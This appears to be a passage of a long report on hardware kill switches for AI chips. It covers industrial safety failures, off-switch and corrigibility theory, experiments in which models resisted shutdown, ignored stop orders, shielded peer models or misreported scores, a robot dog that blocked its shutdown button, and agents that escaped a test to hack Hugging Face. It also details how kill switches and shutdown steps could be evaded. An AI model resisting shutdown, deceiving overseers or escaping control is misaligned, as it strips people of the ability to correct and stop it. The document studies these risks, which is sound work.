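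In both accounts, the pods had faults that nobody on the rig knew about. The crew tested the ram every week by closing it at low pressure, but the emergency system used a separate high-pressure control. No regulation required anyone to test the dead-man system. A study for the American regulator had warned in 2003 that such systems had essentially no way to detect their own faults, so people might not learn of a fault until an emergency.

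A complete test of the dead-man system might not have revealed the wiring faults either. If either pod worked, the ram would close, and the crew would have had no sign that the other pod was broken. The Board says that to find the faults, the crew would have had to test each of the four electronic modules, two in each pod, separately. The manufacturer tested them this way at the factory, and those tests would have revealed either wiring fault.

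Petrie's security blocks would create the same problem on a larger scale. If the authority withholds all licences and the chip stops, the test proves only that some of the blocks work. Thousands of others could be stuck in the "allowed" position. To check each block, testers could license every block except one, confirm that the chip fails, and repeat for the next block. At one second per block, 10,000 blocks would take almost three hours. A manufacturer might be willing to do this once, but owners would probably object to doing it every month.

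A device in perfect working order can also be unable to do its job. For most of the drilling before the accident, the crew had used thicker pipe that the ram could not reliably cut, although it had cut such pipe once, in 2003. Drilling companies do not regularly test a ram by cutting pipe, because that can damage it. Tests of an AI kill switch could have a similar gap if operators tested it only on idle chips and then first needed it during a large job.

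### The Triton malware, 2017

The devices at Salem and on Deepwater Horizon failed without sabotage, but in 2017 someone attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

The plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, which could shut down machinery when conditions became dangerous. The controllers were certified for use in SIL 3 systems. Each had three processors that ran the same program and voted on the result, so that a random fault in one could neither stop the plant nor prevent a shutdown. Each also had a physical key that could block changes to its program.

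Intruders reached the controllers through the plant's computer network and installed malware, later called Triton. The security company FireEye, which investigated the attack, disclosed it in December 2017 and reported that some controllers had shut down the plant after a check found a mismatch between the programs on their processors. A US indictment made public in 2022 charged an employee of a Russian government research institute. Prosecutors said the malware was supposed to leave the safety system looking normal while no longer protecting the plant, but it caused two emergency shutdowns instead.

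The plant was lucky that the intruders made a mistake. Three processors protect against random faults, which are unlikely to strike two of them in the same way at once, but not against an intruder who changes the program on all three. The key could have prevented those changes, but the plant had left it in the position that allowed them. The SIL 3 figure did not include the likelihood of an intrusion or of the key being left in that position.

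This is an argument for giving AI chips a fixed circuit that no software can change, as Forzani proposes. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design has updatable firmware, so its safety would depend on how well people controlled the updates. But nobody can repair a design mistake in a fixed circuit after the chip leaves the factory.

### Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021

Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining failed without a fault or an attack. Before the RTX 3060 went on sale in February 2021, the company said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia itself released a test driver that removed it. The company withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep their copies.

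Nvidia's engineers had included the code for their own development work. The makers of a kill switch would also need to run chips while testing them, repairing them and investigating false stops, and they might create special licences or firmware to do so. If someone released one of these by mistake, every chip would accept it as genuine, even with all 10,000 security blocks working perfectly, because a signature shows who approved a message but not whether they should have.

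The standard formulas are of little use for estimating the probability of such a mistake, which depends on how many people can sign a release, who checks their work and whether a development licence works on chips outside the laboratory. Designers could limit the damage by tying each development licence to a few specific chips. Licences for Petrie's main blocks already work much like this, since each one works on only one block.

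### When someone looks for the failing case

The probability of failure on demand is an average that assumes emergencies occur independently of the device's condition. At Salem, for example, the stuck breakers did not cause the low water level in the steam generator. The assumption is reasonable for leaks, fires and equipment faults, but not for an opponent, who can choose when, where and how to create the emergency.

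The device described above has 0.02 hidden failures a year, yearly tests and an average probability of failure on demand of 0.01. An opponent who knows the test schedule can act just before a test, when the chance of a hidden failure is about 0.02. If 1,000 data centres each have such a device, about ten of the devices will be broken at any given time. An opponent who can find out which ones are broken can choose one of those sites, where the switch is certain to fail. The calculated average is still correct, but it doesn't describe the risk from an opponent who can choose when or where to act.

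Design mistakes give an opponent a larger advantage. Suppose a kill switch fails under only one in a million combinations of conditions. In ordinary emergencies, it would fail about once in every million uses. But someone who could test 10,000 combinations a day on their own chips would find one that works in about 100 days, on average, and could then make the switch fail every time on every chip with the same design. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke the protections of several kinds of hardware that companies had trusted to keep secrets and enforce restrictions.

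Even a long series of successful tests can miss a design mistake shared by every device. To be 95 per cent confident that a device fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. A data centre with 10,000 chips could run that many in three months by testing each chip once a month. The results would be good evidence about random faults under test conditions, but weak evidence about a shared design mistake, because every chip would pass as long as the tests missed the combination of conditions that causes the failure.

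An estimate for an attack has to include the chance that the opponent already knows a way round the switch. Suppose that chance is 5 per cent, and random faults would otherwise cause the switch to fail 0.05 per cent of the time, which is in the SIL 3 band:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.0505

The switch would fail about once in 20 attempts, which puts it in SIL 1. Eliminating every random fault would reduce the chance of failure only from 5.05 to 5 per cent. Calculating the risk from random faults is still worthwhile, because a switch that fails too often by accident won't be reliable against an attacker either, but the result is only a minimum for the overall risk.

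There are no failure records from which to calculate the 5 per cent. Engineers could get some evidence by paying skilled people to attack a finished chip and recording how much time, equipment and inside knowledge they needed. Nobody can yet test Petrie's security blocks or Forzani's trigger circuit this way, because nobody has manufactured a chip that contains either.

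## Would an AI system let the switch be used?

In a loss-of-control emergency, the AI system that people are trying to stop might itself look for a way around the kill switch. Whether it does depends on its goals and what it would lose by stopping. Researchers have studied this mathematically for more than a decade. More recently, they have also ordered AI agents to stop and counted how many carried on.

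### The coffee argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to disable its off switch first. In a passage that Conitzer (2026) quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Russell extends the argument to "more or less any definite objective", including curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi.

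A machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even without a survival instinct. Suppose delivering coffee is worth 10 points to it, and people switch it off before it finishes one time in five. Leaving the switch alone is worth 8 points on average and disabling it is worth 10, so the machine gains by disabling the switch if doing so loses it less than 2 points.

A system can also learn to resist by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more numerical rewards. If interruptions reduce its rewards, it may learn to avoid being interrupted. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University looked for ways to prevent this, as the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* describes. They found that one common algorithm, Q-learning, already avoids the problem. It values each action as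 if the system will do its best afterwards, so an interruption doesn't make the action look worse. A related algorithm, Sarsa, learns from whatever the system did next, including during interruptions, so it has to be modified. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every algorithm would be so easy to fix.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the coffee argument because an AI system may have several goals at once. Staying on helps it fetch coffee, but if it also has the goal of respecting people's wishes, resisting them works against that goal. Thorstad compares such a system to his dog, which would like to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. He adds that an argument about catastrophe has to cover situations in which the system's own actions would cause one, and that a catastrophe would set back many of the goals a system might have.

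Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a more worrying result in 2023. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit a system's good behaviour so far. They constructed an unfamiliar situation in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown, because a system that stays on can reach many more outcomes. Thorstad rejects the assumption, arguing that a model which has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

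He is probably right about most current models, which often apply what they have learned to new situations. But people would most need a kill switch when training had failed to give a system the right goals, and then they couldn't rely on its goals to make it accept the switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would do better by leaving its off switch enabled. The robot aims to do whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

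Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. If the person always judges correctly, the three options have these average values:

Act: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Defer: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly, deferring to them is never worse for the robot than its other options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, because the person will allow a good action and block a bad one.

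The result changes if the robot is certain and the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is sure that the action is worth +10, and the person wrongly switches it off one time in ten. Deferring is then worth 9 on average, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

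Most real cases would fall in between. In the table, the possible values are still +10 and −20, and the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.89 |

Acting becomes better than deferring once the robot's confidence reaches just under 95 per cent. But that confidence may be misplaced, and people most need to stop a robot when it is confident and wrong.

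Uncertainty about what people want can lead a robot to let them switch it off, but a robot with no idea what they want is useless to them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, say the design requires a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) modelled a person who communicates preferences imperfectly, and found that a robot without uncertainty would disable its off switch.

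The game also leaves out other ways of learning what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn this might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself whether to stop.

### Building a system that accepts correction

A system can be uncertain about the details of its goal and still have the wrong goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

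The paper "Corrigibility" aims for an AI system that has no reason to resist being changed or turned off. Its definition of corrigibility has four parts. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety devices, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

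An obvious approach is to reward the system for shutting down when somebody presses a button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the system's normal work is worth 10 points if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%.

- If shutting down earns 2 points, leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average. Blocking the button at a cost of 1 point is worth 9, so the system resists.
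- If shutting down earns 20 points, leaving the button alone is worth 15. Getting someone to press it is worth 20, so the system has a reason to misbehave until somebody does.
- If shutting down earns 10 points, the system gains nothing by interfering.

The balance doesn't last, because the value of the system's work changes. If an unexpected success raises that value to 50 points, the system again gains by blocking the button. Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference, which continually adjusts the reward so that its expected value is always the same whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues found two flaws in the version they studied.

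One problem concerns the things that the system builds. Suppose it writes software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the stop button would take only a little extra work, but the system wouldn't do it, because the adjustment compensates it for anything it would lose in a shutdown.

The other flaw gives the system a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss will give the system 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 if it does nothing. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, when the system gets 10 points. Utility indifference would give it the same 10 points when the arm pressed the button, so building the arm would raise its expected score from 5 to 10. A more powerful system could use the same trick to take wild gambles and shut itself down whenever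 it lost.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives a simple explanation of why such schemes fail. Suppose people want a robot to try to deliver coffee quickly, without trying to cause or prevent its own shutdown. If the robot values shutdown exactly as much as slow coffee, and exactly as much as fast coffee, it must value slow and fast coffee equally, so it has no reason to hurry. To behave as people want, it must have no ranking between shutdown and coffee. Standard models of rational choice don't allow that, because they assume an agent ranks every pair of outcomes as better, worse or equal.

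In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that agents whose preferences meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button, to keep people from pressing it or to get it pressed, even when the agents lose something by interfering. He has since worked on training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad describes a test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in simple grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. After training, the agents chose the game's length almost at random and then collected nearly as many coins as possible in that time.

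Thorstad argues that this makes agents less useful. The agent chooses the short game about half the time, no matter how many extra coins a longer game offers. The loss of usefulness in real work would depend on how often an agent could do its job better by running longer, which may be common in long projects.

### Making shutdown the goal

Another approach is to build a system that tries to get itself shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposed this, and Conitzer later developed a version that works like the safety valve on a boiler. Conitzer's system always has shutdown as its main goal, but can reach the off switch only if it gains a capability its makers consider dangerous. Until then, its best option is to pursue a secondary goal, such as helping people.

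Conitzer would put the system inside two sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has the off switch just outside it. For example, if the makers worry about the system gaining unrestricted access to the web, they could set up a web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they could have the inner sandbox open if the system solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating the system's users.

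Conitzer sketches a proof that people using this scheme would never create a dangerous system, but it requires strong assumptions:

1. The makers anticipate every dangerous capability and provide a way to the switch that requires slightly less ability.
2. AI capabilities grow gradually enough for people to test a system that can reach the switch but isn't yet dangerous.
3. That system uses the switch immediately.
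4. People then stop building more powerful systems.

Human behaviour may be the weakest point. When a system shuts itself down, its makers lose a product, which they could recover by strengthening the inner sandbox. Conitzer warns that developers might do this repeatedly, each accepting a little more risk than the last. People might also come to depend on a system that runs for years before finding a way to shut itself down.

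A system with the goal of being shut down could also do damage in pursuing it. Soares and colleagues warned that a system rewarded too highly for shutdown might harm people to make them press the button, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. Conitzer's system might destroy a great deal to make sure it was off, or acquire resources if it was uncertain whether the button had worked. He imagines a virtual button. A reliable hardware switch might reduce that uncertainty, though it would then be carrying out the system's own goal.

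### Self-preservation or confused instructions?

Nobody has built the idealised agents in these proofs, so researchers have tested how existing models respond to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran one of the best-known experiments, which Thorstad summarises. They gave 13 models a list of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

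The researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had not told them to accept shutdown. When they added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate to 67 per cent, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2 per cent.

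In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the same test. The team read the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and attributed its resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the team made clear that accepting shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down also eliminated resistance, as did telling them they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after being told it would be wiped.

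This evidence favors unclear instructions over self-preservation as the explanation for resisting shutdown, at least for the models in these tests. But it doesn't refute the coffee argument, in which the machine resists only because it hasn't finished its job. A model that keeps working because it misinterprets its priorities is just as hard to stop as one that acts to preserve itself, although clearer instructions are more likely to help in the first case.

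### How often newer models ignore a stop order

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that removes much of this ambiguity. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work, then asked a model to continue from that point. The model could stop, postpone stopping or refuse. It could also ask to have the request's digital signature checked, to make sure the request came from its trusted operator and not an attacker.

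The six kinds of request included a plain "Stop now, please", an emergency halt from a human overseer and a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its budget. Seven models each received every kind of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 trials. Two-thirds of the recordings came from two standard software tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The table shows how often each model failed to comply.

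| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench without signature checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

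These rates are far lower than those in the maths experiment, but the tests are too different to compare directly. Even a low rate matters when many agents are running. If an operator ordered 10,000 agents to stop and 0.3 per cent ignored the order, 30 would keep running.

The last column comes from a smaller set of runs in which models could not check who had sent the request. Most models complied much less often in these runs. Some of that caution is useful, because an attacker can also tell an agent to stop. When Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Grok 4.6 in 15. Claude Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. Without a signature check, a model that readily obeys its operator may also obey an impostor.

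In the SWE-chat sessions, about 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubts about the sender don't explain every failure. In about a quarter of all non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model's stated reason was that its task came first. In others, it was that the task was nearly finished. Kimi sometimes treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. In most of the non-compliant responses in the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench trials, the model continued the task without openly refusing or postponing, so someone watching only for refusals would have missed them.

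Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average was about 95 per cent for SWE-bench and 98 per cent for Terminal-Bench, but 79 per cent for SWE-chat, close to the 81 per cent for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary work, though they cover only 50 sessions, all in software development.

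### A red button on a robot dog

A shutdown button can be physical without being a hardware kill switch. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog and had instructions to patrol a room. The model could see through the dog's camera. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the dog down at its next action.

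When the model saw someone press the button, it prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten robot trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, assuming it stayed the same from trial to trial. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

The model could resist because the button's signal passed through software it could change. If the button had cut power to the dog's motors directly, nothing the model did in software after the press could have kept the dog moving. The industrial stop buttons described earlier work this way, and Forzani's trigger circuit is meant to give an AI chip the same protection.

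### What a hardware switch leaves open

A hardware switch that works as designed would also have stopped every agent in the ShutdownMod trials that ignored a genuine request. But it doesn't remove any reason a system has to avoid shutdown, and the system can act on that reason before anyone uses the switch.

In the off-switch game, the robot that was certain of its action could get 10 points by disabling the switch or 9 by deferring. If the switch is in hardware that the robot can't alter, it loses the 10-point option. But if it can always persuade the person not to press the switch, and loses half a point for the effort, it gets 9.5 points, which is still more than it gets by deferring.

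Soares and colleagues criticise this kind of safeguard, comparing it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They consider it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system more intelligent than its makers may find a way round limits they thought were solid. This is a good reason not to rely on a hardware switch alone, but a weaker reason to leave it out, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable system has no reason to resist.

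A hardware switch can also be dangerous to use on a system that is controlling other machines. Soares and colleagues ask what shutdown should mean for a system partway through constructing a building, where stopping all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. A corrigible system could lower its loads before stopping, which would be impossible if its chip had already lost permission to compute.

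A system that expects people to correct it may behave well until they no longer can. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that pursues its programmers' intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this change in behavior a "treacherous turn". A reliable hardware switch could make this strategy more attractive, because open resistance would fail. In a shutdown test, such a system would look the same as one that accepts correction. On-chip monitors or other checks on a model's reasoning might reveal the difference, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

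The system could also influence the people who decide whether to use the switch. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score in their test. The system might not need to deceive anyone. Conitzer notes that people may struggle to judge whether a system is dangerous, and may be tempted to keep it running because it is useful. Licences would not remove this problem, because an authority that renewed them automatically would keep the system running until something raised an alarm.

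AI models may also help to decide whether other AI models stay on. Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect one another from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often, according to Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026). In 99.7 per cent of trials, it prevented the shutdown of AI agents that it had reason to trust. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes notes in which the same model weighed reporting accurate scores against protecting its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. When a model refuses openly, people at least know that they need another source of advice, whereas a false report could leave them with no reason to use the switch, even if it works perfectly.

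Finally, the system might already be running elsewhere. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) says, "There's no single plug to pull."

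## Could a shutdown reach every copy in time?

A hardware kill switch stops only the machine that contains it, but copies of a model's weights can run on many machines. To stop a model everywhere, people would have to find every machine with a copy and stop them all before anyone, including the model itself, could make another.

### How few chips a copy needs

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. An H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the number needed to hold one copy is:

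1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 12.5

Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so two servers with 16 accelerators would be enough. Training takes far more. If the training run needs 10²⁶ operations and lasts 100 days, and each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the developer needs at least this many:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 11,600

That is about 700 times as many as it takes to run one copy. The Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dangerous system could therefore run in many more places than it could have been trained in, and that these places are smaller and harder to spot.

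Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and after that they can't recall the file or shut down other people's copies. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, ran a Chinese model on its own machines while defending itself against an attack in July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). The model's developer could not have switched that copy off.

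A developer that keeps its model's weights secret initially controls every copy. It loses that control if someone steals the weights, the model copies itself to outside machines, or the developer lets customers run the model on their own hardware.

### Six steps, from monitoring to the power supply

Colgan and colleagues describe six increasingly drastic ways to stop a system that has escaped its operator's control.

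| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network and cancel its passwords and keys | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
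| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't respond or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force other companies to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operator | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the system is using computers abroad |

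To show how several steps could fail together, they imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts for itself, so nobody knows everything it can access, and it gives the firm false logs. The original developer cannot shut it down because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted model or its hardware.

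The steps are not independent. If they were, and each had an even chance of working, all six would fail only about once in 64 attempts. But one successful deception could keep the monitors from raising an alarm, prevent the operator from seeing a reason to act, and leave officials with nothing to justify an order. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system would try to cause this combination of failures, which makes them a common-cause failure.

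Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. On the network, for example, a company can block one internet address or disconnect many. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider might only have to block the criminal's address or account, because the model is still where the provider put it.

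Responders can limit a shutdown to the chips running a model only if they know which chips those are. If they knew that a model was using 16 of the 100,000 accelerators in a data centre, but not which 16, they would have to stop all 100,000, even though 99.98 per cent of them would not be running the model.

### Why cutting grid power might not work

Data centres have batteries that take over almost immediately when the grid fails, and generators that then start and run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

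Northern Virginia, which has an unusually dense cluster of data centres, has had several events of this kind. Wharton (2026) reports in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that a fault on a high-voltage line at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026 caused about 3,800 megawatts of demand to move from the grid to backup power. It was the largest such transfer that PJM, the region's grid operator, had experienced. Wharton lists similar events in July 2024 and February 2025.

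Data centres used backup power for several days after a fire at a Virginia substation in the summer of 2025, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites the state's environmental agency. A rogue model at one of those sites could have kept running the whole time.

S&P Global describes a US emergency order, in force from 1 to 6 July 2026, that allowed grid companies to cut grid supplies to data centres and other large users with backup generators if homes would otherwise lose power. The order covered these users because they could keep running without the grid, so it would have been useless for stopping an AI system.

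Disconnecting many data centres at once could also disturb the grid. In the July 2026 event, the loss of the first 2,970 megawatts of demand caused high voltages, and a second group of data centres then disconnected, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM reports large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. Officials who wanted to cut off several large sites might therefore have to do it in stages, which would take longer.

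Some companies plan to build large data centres with their own power plants and no grid connection. A utility could not cut their power. But Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports doubts about their reliability, so more of these sites may end up on the grid than their owners hope.

Someone inside the building can avoid all these problems by switching off the servers, whatever their power source. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, who considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" but a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". A local cut-off still requires the operator's cooperation or a way for officials to enter the building.

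A kill switch inside the chips would add an option that the six steps lack. A chip whose licence had expired would stop even on diesel power, and the operator would not have to cooperate. The authority would still have to know which chips to stop, and the model would have to be running on chips with the switch.

### The chips that came before the switch

Suppose there are a million accelerators in the world when manufacturers start putting a kill switch in every new one. If the total doubles every year and nobody retires any chips, the numbers change as follows:

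| Years since switches became standard | All accelerators | With a switch | Without a switch | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0 | 1 million | 100% |
| 1 | 2 million | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| 2 | 4 million | 3 million | 1 million | 25% |
| 3 | 8 million | 7 million | 1 million | 12.5% |
| 5 | 32 million | 31 million | 1 million | about 3% |

After two years, a quarter of the accelerators have no switch, which is as many as the entire original fleet. The number of chips without a switch never falls, even as their percentage does. At 16 accelerators per copy, a million of these chips could run 62,500 copies of the trillion-weight model.

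If newer chips were faster, the older chips' share of total computing power would be smaller than their share of the stock. With new chips twice as fast, the original fleet would provide one-seventh of the computing power after two years instead of a quarter. But it could still run as many copies as before.

The number of chips without a kill switch will keep growing until manufacturers start fitting switches. Petrie estimated two to four years for hardware licensing. If switches take as long and the number of chips without one doubles every year, it will reach 4 to 16 times what it is today.

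Owners eventually retire chips, but a retired chip can still work. If a data centre sells its old accelerators to a smaller company, the chips are no longer used for frontier AI development and become harder to track. Coverage improves only if somebody destroys the old chips or adds a switch to them. Firmware licensing could add a switch to chips with the right security features, but an owner who didn't want one could refuse to install the new firmware unless something else forced the update.

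A rule for data-centre accelerators would also leave out gaming cards. Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the models that sometimes ignored stop requests in the ShutdownMod tests, has 27 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming card.

Chips without switches could also come from abroad. Axios reports that CNAS, which proposed operating licences, says countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate so that all of those chips had the mechanism.

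### Do the strongest models need large sites?

A defender of kill switches could reply that a shutdown doesn't have to reach every copy of every model. The most dangerous systems will probably be the most capable ones, and these need large data centres that are easy to find and have known owners. If so, switches at a few dozen sites might be enough.

The reply is strongest for training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that without restrictions, large training runs will mostly take place in a few big data centres. But they warn that a ban would give developers a reason to hide their work by splitting it among many smaller sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. Kill switches could have the same effect if developers who feared a shutdown avoided large sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory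 onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

The reply also works for a finished model whose weights have never left its developer's data centres, because a switch there would reach every copy, however little computing each one needed. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring it closely. Once copies have left, somebody would have to know about and monitor all of them, which is much harder.

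For a model that has already spread, the reply depends on how much computing the harm requires. Suppose one copy on 16 accelerators can run 100 agents at once. An attack that needed 100 agents could run on two servers in a rented room. An attack that needed a million agents would take 10,000 copies and 160,000 accelerators, and somebody would probably notice the electricity bill. (The figure of 100 agents is invented, and the real number depends on the model and the work.)

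A kill switch at large computing sites could limit what an escaped model did on a huge scale, but it might not stop a few agents from breaking into hospital computer systems. It would offer little protection against models with published weights, stolen copies or systems small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The set of models that need large sites would also change, because developers keep finding ways to get similar abilities from less computing.

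### Eleven days in July

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models ran as agents in a closed test environment, where OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards turned off. They left that environment to look for material that would help them solve the test. OpenAI's technical report gives this timeline, with times in UTC:

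| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to take a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face ends |
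| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI begins the investigation that uncovers OpenAI's role |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks all new runs of the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The 19 July alert came about eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet, and staff began to stop the tests five and a half hours later. Noticing the problem took 98 per cent of the total time, so a kill switch that worked in microseconds instead of minutes would have made almost no difference.

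Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It had ended the intrusion itself two days after detecting it. Hugging Face could see the damage but had no control over the machines running the agents, and the company that controlled those machines did not know about the damage.

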